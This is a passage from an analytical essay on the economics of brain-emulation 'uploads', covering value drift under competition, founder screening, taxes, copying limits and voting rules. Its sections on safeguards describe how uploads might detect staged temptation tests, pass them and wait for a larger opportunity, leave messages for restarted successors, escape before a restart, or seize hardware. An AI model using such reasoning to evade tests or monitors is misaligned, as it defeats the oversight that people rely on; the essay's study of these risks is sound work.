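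But a lineage of minds that plan could foresee this outcome, put music aside during a race and return to it later, just as a kind lineage could postpone its gifts. Tomasik agreed with Christiano that selection on values weakens among agents who plan this way. He still expected competition to remove much of today's altruism, because a lot of it comes from emotions that serve no long-term plan. He was also wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change, because people can easily build convincing ones for opposite conclusions.

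Saved snapshots would make some losses reversible. Mills and colleagues kept frozen samples from every stage, so they could regrow the earlier forms, although the RNA itself could not recover what it had lost. If anyone still wanted to, a lineage with an old snapshot could likewise restart a member who loved music.

### Whether competition sacrifices every other value

Scott Alexander made the general form of this argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). Suppose people are competing for one thing and can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make that sacrifice prosper, and the others must follow or be replaced. According to the summary *Notes From Moloch*, everyone ends up as competitive as before, but the sacrificed value is gone.

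For example, suppose clients spend 300 a month on Flora's contracts, enough to support 25 copies of her at 12 each. If one copy gives up her evening music and drafts 10 percent more contracts, she earns more. If all 25 do it, contracts become about 9 percent cheaper, and each copy still earns 12 but has lost her music. Their clients get more contracts for the same money.

Alexander listed several things that slow this process, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination, and argued that technology would weaken all of them. Uploads are a good example of weakened physical limits, since replacing tired workers with fresh copies would stop fatigue from limiting work.

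Armstrong replied that competition need not eliminate everything people value. He distinguished "or" contests, which can be won with enough of one quality alone, from "and" contests, which require a minimum of several. His example was elections, where candidates might win on appearance alone or might also need some real achievements.

How clients combine scores can make a large difference to how a worker should spend her time. Suppose a lawyer divides ten hours between speed, which earns 2 points an hour, and care, which earns 1. If clients add the points, she should spend all ten hours on speed. If they judge her by the lower of the two scores, she should spend two-thirds of her time on care.

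Armstrong also thought that better information would help. Alexander had imagined coffee growers who use a pesticide that raises their yield but makes customers ill. Armstrong replied that such a story is easy to publicize and that customers would then buy elsewhere. Both replies work best for qualities that buyers care about. Clients can insist on careful contracts, but the lawyer's enjoyment of her evenings is not part of what they buy. An "and" contest would protect that enjoyment only if unhappy lawyers drafted worse contracts, or if enough clients refused to deal with firms that made their workers unhappy.

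### Whether a poor upload could be happy

In *Superintelligence 18*, one contributor expected poor uploads to live in luxurious surroundings, free of hunger and pain. This was apparently Hanson, since the next person addressed him as Robin. He argued that most people who ever lived were poor, but the typical poor person did not live like a slave. Another contributor objected that comfort is a distraction, so uploads indifferent to it would outcompete the others. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being too distracting.

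A beautiful virtual office takes little computing power compared with a mind, and many copies could share it, which supports Hanson here. Removing a founder's capacity to enjoy the view would also take work and might damage something useful. It is harder to argue that free time would survive, because it uses the same expensive hardware as work.

Bostrom later asked whether constant work would feel bad. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he warned readers not to judge how an upload would feel by imagining themselves working constantly and never seeing their loved ones again. How people feel at work today is a slightly better guide. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he also thought that selection would probably favor people who like working, and that happiness might or might not make them work harder.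 Competition will preserve happiness if happy workers do better work, but if anxious workers do, it will spread anxiety even where working conditions are pleasant.

Hanson compared people who reject this future to parents who disown their children. Foragers criticized neighboring farmers, and farmers criticized industrial society. He advised readers to study how uploads would see their own lives, including what they would enjoy and take pride in, before deciding that those lives betrayed human values. He accepted that some people might still reject such lives afterward and said he could not confidently call those people wrong. In the same discussion, the contributor addressed as Robin argued that everyone could be rich only if society strictly limited population growth, which would leave those never created with the worst poverty. This argument persuades only people who think someone can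 lose by never existing.

None of this answers the outsourcing scenario, in which there may be nobody to enjoy the office or be proud of the work, as Hanson's defense requires.

### Spending everything on the race for space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a competition in which the winners have almost nothing to spare. Colonists spread from one origin by sending "seeds", craft that can start a new colony, to "oases" such as stars. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. The colonists have varied aims, and no authority controls them. After enough generations, the leading edge contains only those who sustain the highest average speed, whatever they originally wanted.

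Suppose a colony builds up resources *R*, each seed costs *C* to launch, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The number of surviving seeds is then

*G* = *R*/(*CA*).

If *G*, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, were 1,000, a colony could launch sooner or send faster, riskier seeds, and its line would still survive. Some colony would do so and pull ahead, and others would outpace it in the same way until *G* fell to 1. At a stable leading edge, only one seed from each colony survives on average, however many it sends.

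The same pressure makes sturdier seeds enormously valuable. If the risk per unit of distance is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. Colonists would therefore value a million such seeds as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because the colonists use up whatever helps them grow quickly and abandon the rest.

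In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a later, less technical version, Hanson wrote that these colonists would devote few resources to luxuries but could "still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives". He estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

Selection in the model depends on many rounds of colonization. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations. If colonists could travel much farther in one journey, there would be few generations, and the first colonists' values might last.

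Even in Hanson's model, life behind the frontier could be very different from life on it. In 1998 he expected most stragglers to hurry after the leading edge. In the 2008 version he added that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources behind at some oases. Colonists who stayed there could fill the surrounding region, and invaders would need too many resources to remove them. Because the race selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind, Hanson thought the character of these settled regions might depend on fairly arbitrary details of who stayed.

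## Screening uploads and preventing dangerous variants

Selection among exact copies can only spread dispositions that some upload already has. One remedy is therefore to keep dangerous dispositions out of the upload population, first by screening the founders and then by preventing harmful changes in their copies.

### Choosing the founders

Shulman thought we might do best to shape the character of early uploads through careful selection, testing and cultivation. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, also recommended screening the first uploads, because they would probably have great power over the society that followed. The screening would aim to exclude people who are highly manipulative, narcissistic, callous or sadistic.

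Suppose 1,000 people volunteer as founders and 1 percent of them, or ten people, have a dangerous disposition. If a test has a 99 percent chance of catching each of the ten, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, which leaves about a 10 percent chance that at least one gets through. That risk rises quickly if dangerous dispositions are more common or the test is worse.

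| Carriers among 1,000 volunteers | Chance of a miss if the test catches 99% | Chance of a miss if the test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 45 | 36% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The first two rows roughly match estimates for psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, deceit and lack of guilt. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults. It estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths using all the studies' measures, but only 1.2 percent using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical measure. Rates were higher in samples from companies and other organizations than among students or the general public, which matters if employers choose founders from successful executives.

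Volunteers may also differ from the public. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 adults to judge a fictional scientist who uploads his own mind. People who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, approved more. Psychopathy did not predict approval. The researchers did not ask whether participants would volunteer, so the result is only a weak reason to expect more carriers among founders.

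If a dangerous disposition also speeds up copying, missing one upload that has it may be enough for its copies to become most of the population. At the rates in the earlier monthly example, a single fast copier's lineage grows from 1 in 1,000 founders to 99 percent of the population in 33 months.

Starting with 50 founders instead of 1,000, at the same prevalence and with the same 99 percent test, reduces the chance that a carrier gets through to about 0.5 percent. But the quirks of those 50 people would then shape the whole population.

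### What present tests can detect

No existing test comes close to catching 99 percent of dangerous people without rejecting most of the harmless ones. A trained rater completes the Psychopathy Checklist by scoring 20 items based on an interview and the person's records. *Predicting Institutional Violence* reports that agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 in research settings but ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 in field use. At 0.45, less than half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the people tested, and even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were correct.

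The checklist also gives points for juvenile delinquency and parole violations, so a careful manipulator with a clean record scores lower. Althaus and Baumann consider such people the most dangerous. Someone who is cruel and manipulative but controls their impulses has no reason to see a therapist and will probably avoid conviction. Clara, the lawyer who steals only when she expects to get away with it, fits this description.

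Questionnaires are even easier to fake. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* describes a study in which half of the people who scored below the cut-off for psychopathy gave answers that made them look unusually virtuous, compared with only 12 percent of those above it. Many of the low scorers may have been hiding psychopathic traits, although people with those traits may just care less about seeming good. Questions designed to catch fakers do not solve this problem. According to *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, they often measure real personality instead, so a person who truthfully claims never to swear can look like a liar.

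A strict cut-off on a polygraph test, which records signs such as heart rate and sweating, can flag most truthful people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in the laboratory studies it reviewed. This means that, given one liar and one truthful person, the test rates the liar as more deceptive 86 percent of the time. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 99 percent of liars also flags 79 percent of truthful people. With that cut-off, a test this accurate would reject about 780 harmless people among the 1,000 volunteers to catch ten carriers. A cut-off that caught eight of the ten would still reject about 240 harmless people.

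The National Research Council warned of the same trade-off for security agencies, which might sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to catch one spy. It called the evidence on polygraphs "scanty and scientifically weak". Polygraph tests are also meant to detect lies about what someone has done, and a volunteer who has never had a chance to do harm would have no harmful acts to hide.

Althaus and Baumann hoped for tests that nobody could fake, perhaps based on how the brain responds to another person's pain. Uploads would make such tests easier to run, since testers could record everything that happens in an emulated brain. But testers would still need to know which patterns to look for, and if they learned these from diagnosed psychopaths, they might miss psychopaths who are careful enough to avoid diagnosis.

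### Verifying copies and staging temptations

Comparing each copy with the original is the easiest safeguard. The repeated checks that Bostrom described would catch almost all copying errors, but they would also approve accurate copies of a dangerous original. An intruder who controls the machine that does the comparing can make it approve anything. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that openly sharing emulation technology would probably make it safer if people can secure the computers that run uploads, but more dangerous if they can't.

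Testers can put copies of an upload through staged temptations, as Shulman suggested. If copies of a saved state give in to one temptation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen. At a thousand times human speed, one machine could run 3,000 hour-long trials in three hours, which would be impossible with a human job applicant.

A saved state that passes all 3,000 trials may still be unsafe, because its copies might give in to almost 1 in 1,000 temptations. If an employer ran a million copies and each faced one real temptation, almost a thousand could give in.

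Copies may also guess that a temptation is staged. Hanson expects this suspicion to make uploads especially loyal and reliable in unusual situations. That protects employers, but it makes good behavior weak evidence of good character. Suppose an upload gains *G* from a betrayal if the opportunity is real and loses *L* if it is staged. If the upload cannot tell the two apart, it loses on average by betraying once the ratio of staged to real opportunities exceeds *G*/*L*. To deter a theft worth twice the punishment, testers need more than two staged opportunities for each real one. To deter a seizure of most of the world's hardware, they might need millions of convincing ones. A patient and ruthless upload could pass every ordinary test and wait for an opportunity too large for testers to stage.

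### Limiting edits to minds

An upload that passes every test can still become dangerous if someone edits its mind. Shulman expected that uploads might have to adopt edits that raised productivity to survive competition, even if those edits also increased the risk of insanity or changed values. Greta's lineage needed to do only 10 percent more work per machine to price Flora out of hers. Flora might therefore accept an edit she thought reckless, unless her rivals had to refuse it too.

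Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" as a less drastic measure than a ban. Before an edit, an upload would give people it trusts the power to reverse the change if they believed its earlier self would not have approved. It could even appoint an unedited copy of itself and give the copy a fixed period to decide. The copy would know the original values firsthand, but it could easily miss a change that appeared only years later or in a rare situation. Pacts also preserve whatever values an upload already has, so Ivo, who reinvests everything he earns, might gladly remove his love of music, and his unedited copy would approve.

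### Restarting workers before they change

Ordinary experience can also change an upload's values. Shulman proposed staffing whole armies, bureaucracies and police forces with copies of trusted saved states and replacing each copy after a short period of work. Replacing copies more often means fewer will have changed at any moment, but they will spend more time catching up.

Suppose a million copies work ten-hour days, and one in 10,000 develops a dangerous disposition each day. Each restarted copy needs two hours to learn what has happened since its state was saved, and restarts are spread evenly over time.

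| Working days between restarts | Working time lost | Changed copies at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50 |
| 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 5,000 |

Catching up would take longer as the saved state aged. A lawyer saved five years ago would have to learn five years of new law after every restart. Hanson expects most uploads to be near their most productive age, a subjective 50 or more, so employers who never updated their saved states would lose valuable experience. But an updated state may also preserve changed values, so the lineage would have to repeat its staged tests after each update.

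Restarting also erases what a copy has learned without changing the conditions that led it to learn it. If a job gives workers good grounds to rebel, restarted copies can discover those grounds again. Some copies might leave messages for their successors, and a daily restart comes too late to stop a copy that needs only an hour to escape.

### Bostrom's case against relying on prevention

Bostrom called prevention a "non-starter" as the main defense. He argued that if minds that sacrifice everything else to copy themselves quickly have an advantage, a few of them are enough to take over, and some living people already have the necessary preferences. Prevention would require removing these people from the population, and he saw no practical and ethical way to do that.

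Founder screening partly answers him, because people with dangerous preferences could go on living as humans. But the screeners would have to control every scanner. They would also need to test for something other than psychopathy, since Bostrom's maximizers need not be cruel. Someone who wants a million copies of themselves and doesn't value leisure could be honest and considerate, and would pass even a perfect test for psychopathy.

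Volunteers differ in how eager they are to copy themselves. If screeners rejected the most eager tenth, selection would favor the most eager of those who remained. The population would still shift toward eager copiers, but more slowly, because the gap between the fastest copiers and the rest would probably be smaller.

Bostrom added that even a perfect choice of founders would not be enough, because growth, learning and enhancement could later turn some uploads into maximizers. If this happened to one upload in a million per subjective year, a billion uploads running at a thousand times human speed would produce about a million new maximizers every calendar year.

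Bostrom concluded that completely preventing dangerous variants might require a static society that banned personal experimentation, enhancement and any social reorganization. He considered such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Frequent restarts from approved states would nearly create one, because nobody could keep a new idea for longer than the restart period.

His argument is strong against relying on prevention alone. It is weaker if someone can detect and stop fast-growing lineages, because prevention then only has to keep them few enough to handle.

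### Moral objections

These safeguards could also wrong the uploads. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that emulates a human brain, calls the result Emma, and tests her by making her believe she has escaped. When she misbehaves, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again, destroying many copies in the process. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, confinement and the stunting of her abilities.

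The company created the danger itself, which weakens any claim of self-defense. Bradley and Saad argue that keeping backups instead of permanently deleting copies creates still more minds in the same position, and that someone must eventually decide what to do with them. They also argue that doubts about whether uploads are conscious don't settle the matter, because even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would make the risks serious, given how many copies there are and how long they live.

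Consent is a more promising defense for uploads of real people than for Emma. She is a composite of thousands of brains, with no earlier self who could have agreed to the process that shaped her. A founder could agree before the scan to restarts and occasional staged tests, without knowing when they would happen. If the founder's copies also see a restart as forgetting a day, the objection to ending them is much weaker. But a copy can change its mind, and if copies are allowed to refuse restarts, the safeguard fails for those that most need to be replaced.

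Testing people's character before allowing them to upload may discriminate unfairly, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, because it judges people by traits they cannot change instead of by what they have done. Governments could also misuse the tests by labeling opponents psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for inborn traits such as intelligence, and that people accept intrusive checks for top-secret jobs. That comparison suits a founder who wants to supply a million workers, but it is weak for a dying person who sees uploading as the only way to survive, particularly if the test wrongly rejects hundreds of harmless people for every ten dangerous ones it catches.

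Tests after the scan could be even harsher. If scanning destroys the brain, a founder whose upload fails a staged test exists only as a file that nobody is willing to run. Screeners could avoid this by letting people who fail live as single uploads who may not copy themselves. This would protect the public only if someone enforced the ban on copying.

### Where screening still helps

Bostrom accepted prevention as a supporting measure when it is cheap, ethical and aimed at a clear, specific harm. One benefit is that it delays the spread of dangerous variants. In the monthly example, ten undetected carriers among 1,000 founders would grow to 99 percent of the population in about 27 months. Catching nine of them delays this by more than six months, or about 550 subjective years for uploads running at a thousand times human speed. Uploads could use that time to develop better tests and agree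 on rules, but humans would still have only the extra six months to decide on anything that required their consent.

Screening works best for small groups with unusual power. If a lineage picks ten people to guard its saved states, and uses the 99 percent test on candidates of whom 1 percent are dangerous, the chance that at least one guard is dangerous is about 0.1 percent. A harmless candidate who is rejected misses out on a job, not a chance at survival. The same reasoning supports strict standards for the first few founders, whose copies would have a head start in experience and wealth, and for anyone with the power to edit other minds.

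## Taxes, copying limits and other ways to change what pays

Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep dangerous dispositions out of the upload population, so he mainly proposed making them unprofitable. He pointed out that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine which types multiply, so a society could arrange these influences to favor eudaemonic agents, the minds that still pursue play, love and art for their own sake. He rejected the objection that this would prop up the weak, because which types are strong depends partly on the rules. He also thought a society need only protect the niches where eudaemonic agents live, and could leave other types alone elsewhere.

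His example was outsourcing, in which uploads rent mental modules instead of using their own abilities. A ban would be wasteful, since outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. If a government instead taxed outsourcing and subsidized minds that stay whole, uploads would outsource only where it saved the most.

### Why a free market might not protect what people value

Bostrom gave three reasons why leisure and art might need a subsidy, even though people who value them can spend their own money on them.

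Property rights are never perfectly secure. Powerful competitors could rob eudaemonic agents openly, or influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favor the competitors. Value drift will also reduce the number of eudaemonic agents unless at least as many uploads acquire a taste for play as lose it.

The third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic minds may be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give 10 to ensure that such minds still exist in the distant future, which would cost 5 million in total. Together they could easily afford it, but one person's 10 makes no noticeable difference, so each spends it on something else and the minds disappear. A tax would solve this problem by making everyone contribute, though it would not stop theft or drift.

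### A tax that keeps shares constant

Suppose that every lineage earns returns at the same rate *g*. Kind lineages hold a share *x* of all wealth and give away a fraction *c* of their returns, while the others reinvest everything. A government taxes the others' returns at a rate *τ* and pays the proceeds to the kind lineages, who reinvest them. Wealth then grows at these rates:

kind lineages: *g*[1 − *c* + *τ*(1 − *x*)/*x*]

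other lineages: *g*(1 − *τ*).

The two growth rates are equal when *τ* = *cx*. If kind lineages hold half of all wealth and give away 5 percent of their returns, the tax is 2.5 percent. The kind lineages get back half of what they give, and both groups grow at 97.5 percent of the full rate.

Protecting a small minority would cost the others very little. If generous lineages held only 1 percent of wealth, a tax of 0.05 percent would keep them at that share. The tax takes no money out of investment, because the lineages that pay it and those that receive it would both reinvest it. It slows long-run growth only by preventing the generous lineages from shrinking.

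The main difficulty is telling the types apart, since any lineage can claim to be kind. Suppose half of the other lineages, by wealth, pretend to be kind to collect the subsidy, so that fewer lineages pay the tax and more share the proceeds. Kind lineages then grow at 95.8 percent of the full rate, taxed lineages at 97.5 percent, and pretenders at 100.8 percent. Kind lineages fall behind the pretenders exactly as fast as they would without a tax, and the subsidy now rewards lying. *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, warns that poorly enforced law selects for cheating as well as for honest success.

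The government could reduce this problem by paying lineages for what they do instead of for their character. If it refunded half of whatever a lineage gave away, a selfish lineage could get the refund only by giving, though it might cheat by giving to its own copies posing as strangers. Enjoyment would be harder to verify than gifts, because an upload could claim a refund for an evening of music and spend the evening planning work. Bostrom's subsidy for whole minds might be easier to check, since inspectors could look for missing parts. He also suggested a complete ban on creating the most dangerous types.

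### Limits on pay and on copying

Other rules would regulate wages or the number of uploads without anyone having to judge character. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) records a 2006 email debate about some of them between Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. Hughes defended minimum wages and limits on reproduction. He also suggested a 50-hour working week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that uploads must use at least 30 percent of their processor time for personal enrichment.

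Taxes, copying limits and similar rules would have different effects in, for example, the market for contract lawyers. Clients spend 300 a month, and Dora, Emil and Flora will accept monthly wages no lower than 60, 30 and 12 respectively.

| Rule | Monthly wage | Lawyers hired | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 25 | Flora's copies |
| Minimum wage of 30 | 30 | 10 | Emil's or Flora's copies |
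| Tax of 18 on each lawyer | 30 before tax | 10 | Flora's copies |
| At most four uploads per lineage | 37.50 | 8 | Four each of Emil and Flora |
| At most two uploads per lineage | 60 | 5 | Two each of Emil and Flora, and Dora |

A flat tax on copies raises money and reduces the number of lawyers, but Flora's lineage still supplies all of them. Selling ten permits to the highest bidders would have the same result. Only the limits on each lineage guarantee Emil a place. Hanson made the same distinction in the debate, arguing that raising wages far above the cost of an upload would require preventing the vast majority of uploads from existing, and that stopping selection would also require severe limits on the number of copies of each individual.

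Even those limits would fail if there were enough founders like Flora. With four uploads allowed per lineage, seven such founders could fill all 25 jobs and bring the wage back to 12. A lineage could also edit a copy slightly and register it as somebody new.

Under a minimum wage, Flora could no longer win jobs by working for less, but employers could still choose the most obedient applicants. Employers would also be tempted to evade the law. Hanson imagined an upload named John Smith who needs 10,000 workers when hardware costs $1 a year per upload and the legal wage is $100 a year. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to complain. Hanson therefore doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

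Fewer copies would lose their jobs under Hughes's rule about processor time. If Flora's copies had been working without a break, they would do 30 percent less work. Clients would pay 43 percent more per contract, and all 25 copies could still earn 12 a month. Uploads who wanted time off would no longer lose work to those who didn't. But employers might favor workers whose hobbies improved their work.

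### Endowments and a basic income

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) tests such rules by asking whether humans would accept them for themselves. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If those rules would be fair to humans who could reproduce that quickly, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

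Requiring a bond to cover each copy's running costs slows copying less when the bond earns a higher return. To cover costs of 10 a month indefinitely, the bond must be 1,000 if it earns 1 percent a month, but only 10 if it earns 100 percent, as it might in an economy that doubles monthly. The requirement would therefore do little to slow copying during such a boom. It would also protect a copy poorly if a lender could put up the money and take it back from the copy's wages. If the law prevented such loans, copies would multiply mostly where rich founders wanted them.

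A basic income could have the opposite effect. Bostrom argued that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads would quickly run out of money if they could copy themselves without limit, even if the economy grew extremely fast. Suppose the government pays each upload more than it costs to run, and can afford a million more recipients. If one upload and its copies double in number every month, they will use up the budget in 20 months. Even if the number of recipients the government could afford doubled every year, the money would last less than two months longer.

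A government could stay solvent by reducing its basic income payment as the population grew, but Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that an equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money according to who benefits most would favor digital minds, since the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a lasting basic income would require either restricting reproduction or treating humans better than other minds with equal moral status.

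Denying payments to illegal copies would protect the budget but harm copies who did not choose to be created. A commenter in *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion, compared the result to slavery. Another suggested that an illegal copy should receive all the legal rights and property of whoever made it. The threat of losing everything might not deter an upload who regarded the copy as herself. And if she made 100 copies before anyone stopped her, each might not be able to live on a hundredth of her property.

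### Rights, liability and votes

Giving uploads legal rights could make predation less profitable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans. It also considers a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would bar anyone from reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. An owner could no longer get around a worker's refusal by restarting the worker from an earlier state. But the essay warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over by giving them more legitimate power.

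Making a whole lineage liable for each member's crimes would target ruthlessness more directly. Hanson later suggested that courts should not punish the other copies if the split happened so long ago that the original could not have foreseen and prevented the crime. If the original could have prevented it, he considered the question open. Edited or anonymous copies could weaken liability, just as they weaken a shared reputation.

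*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, 2026) proposes "algorithmic corporations" to deal with AI agents that, like uploads, can copy themselves, split and vanish. Such a corporation would own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, and the law would tie its actions to a human owner. Courts could similarly require each upload lineage to keep a fund to compensate victims.

Personal punishment works poorly on copies who will die for their lineage. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests directing sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created such minds. One of the two philosophers called the document "the wreckage of an abandoned book project" in an online discussion of it (*comment on propositions concerning digital minds and society*).

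Bostrom and Shulman also argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. In their 2020 paper, they suggested that creators could share their voting power with their copies. An upload and its 99 copies would then each have a hundredth of a vote, and copying would not change the outcome until some of them changed their minds.

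Participants in the online discussion about democracy proposed several alternatives. One was to make copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, much as children wait until they are 18, though the person who suggested this thought uploads could easily cheat a test that required a set amount of divergence. Another was to build a representative from memories contributed by every voter, merging duplicates so that extra copies added nothing.

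Society could also treat each lineage as one citizen, with a single vote and a fixed income however many members it had. Copying would then bring neither political power nor public money. But a billion copies of Flora would have no more say than Emil alone, even after centuries of subjective experience had made them very different from one another. If members could leave and register as new lineages, each departure would create another vote and income, so the state would have to limit departures. Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. That would give Flora's copies a veto without letting them outvote everyone else on every question.

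### Whether copying harms other uploads

All these rules rest on the assumption that unrestricted copying does some harm. The programmer Hal Finney argued for this in a July 2000 mailing-list message to Hanson, *Re: Upload Economics* (Finney 2000). He said that each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning $1 million each to a million copies earning $1,000 each, but might still agree to make one or two more copies, since these would hardly affect wages. If many uploads did this, their individually sensible choices could lead to a result that none of them wanted.

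Hanson (2000) replied that the harm was only a "pecuniary externality", meaning a loss that reaches other people through prices. Someone who makes a better product also hurts competitors, but customers gain more than the competitors lose. He wrote that critics who object to additional people on these grounds usually assume that society should maximize average wealth, however few people that leaves.

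The lawyers' market illustrates his argument. When the wage falls from 100 to 12, Dora, Emil and Flora together lose 198 a month, measured by how far their pay used to exceed the lowest wage each would accept. As the wage falls, clients save on every lawyer they hire, for a total gain of 300 × ln(100/12), or about 636. They could compensate all three founders and still be 438 better off. In Finney's example, total pay is $1 billion in both cases, but the larger number of copies does far more work for that money.

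Two days later, Hanson acknowledged that governments and courts usually don't arrange such compensation. He thought people could protect themselves by owning varied investments. If Emil owned shares in his clients' businesses, he would gain from the cheap contracts that put him out of work. This advice is good for people with savings but of little use to a copy who starts life in debt. Compensation would also have to go to the original founders as fixed sums, because paying every copy would encourage more copying.

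Hanson is convincing about lost wages, but he does not answer Bostrom's argument about public goods. If lineages of kind minds disappeared, people who care which sorts of minds exist would lose something that has no market price. Cheaper contracts would make up for that loss only if people valued them more than what they had lost.

### Who would count as poor

If voters demanded action, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. In the 1994 article, he expected the tax to slow the growth of total wealth, though wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads. He added in a footnote that if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

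In the lawyers' market, however, the copies who kept their jobs would not bear the tax. Flora's copies already earn the least they will accept, so a tax of 18 raises the price clients pay by 18, and 15 of the 25 copies lose their jobs or never start. Most of the burden may therefore fall on copies who no longer exist.

Hughes wanted transfers from rich to poor, regardless of how many copies people had or what kind of body. Hanson repeatedly asked him whom he meant by the poor. Suppose Emil lives on investments that leave him 20 a month after hardware costs, while each of Flora's 25 copies has 2 left. Emil is ten times richer than each copy, but Flora's lineage has 50 in total to his 20, so a tax on rich lineages would take from the poorest individuals. A human with 1,000 a month who needs 950 to survive has more money than any of them, but less to spare relative to basic needs than Flora's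 copies.

Hughes replied that he could favor a roughly equal society without settling these cases, and that only existing people have rights. Hanson believed that creating a life worth living is good in itself, so if a high minimum wage prevented uploads from being created, he considered that a serious loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. Even if possible people don't count, Hughes would have to answer Hanson's question before setting a tax, because whether Flora's copies pay it or receive it depends on whether he counts individuals or lineages.

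Governments might not attempt the transfers that would matter most for selection. *Em Redistribution*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that wages near subsistence would leave less inequality of pay than exists today, but enormous inequality in the size, resources and status of lineages. It argues that history gives little reason to expect societies to redistribute wealth from large lineages to small ones. Hanson denied opposing regulation in general. He and Hughes agreed that a minimum wage for uploads would require global governance, because employers could otherwise move to places without a minimum wage.

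## Whether the rules could be enforced

Competition from abroad could undermine any local restraint on selection, not just a minimum wage. Bostrom argued that a government could decide which uploads multiply inside its borders, but unless its rules happened to maximize output, selection would resume between governments. Governments that cared only about growth would overtake those that protected play or limited copying. The slower ones would become marginal, disappear or drop their rules. He concluded that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could restrain selection permanently.

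Bostrom pointed out that governments that expect to fall behind may relax their rules in advance. Shulman added that a less regulated country might spread its values by force as it grew, and that a large enough lead could let it disarm everyone else.

### How long a rule can last

Suppose countries with 99 percent of the world's wealth adopt a rule that slows their growth by a fraction *s*. One country with the other 1 percent refuses, and its wealth doubles every month. The two sides would have equal wealth after about 6.6/*s* months, by the same formula that applied to Hana's generous lineage and Ivo's selfish one. The table shows how long this takes for rivals of different sizes.

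| Rule slows growth by | Months if the rival starts at 0.01% | Months if it starts at 1% | Months if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 13 | 6 |
| 10% | 133 | 66 | 32 |
| 2.5% | 532 | 265 | 127 |

As with fast and slow copiers, the difference in growth matters much more than the starting share. If one rule slows its followers' growth by a twentieth as much as another, it lasts 20 times as long.

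The tax that kept kind lineages at half of all wealth slowed growth by 2.5 percent. It could last longer than the year or two that Hanson allows for the upload era, even without a world agreement. A tight limit on copying probably could not last that long. Hanson expects an upload economy to grow fast largely because factories can make workers as quickly as other capital, and a copying limit would remove that advantage.

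Bostrom's conclusion may not apply to rules that slow growth only slightly. As in Ivo's case, growth would stop long before the rival caught up. The countries with the rule would still hold most of the world's wealth, and they would lose it only if the rival could buy or seize their hardware.

A small country has grown this much before. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, reports that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95 percent. In the two-type model, the same proportional change in the odds would take it only to about 75 percent, though that might be enough to dominate the rest.

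The other countries would have some time to respond. Even if a rule halved their growth, they would still hold more than 90 percent of the world's wealth after six months. They could refuse to trade with the rival or threaten it with force, but first they would have to know what it was doing.

### Finding hidden hardware

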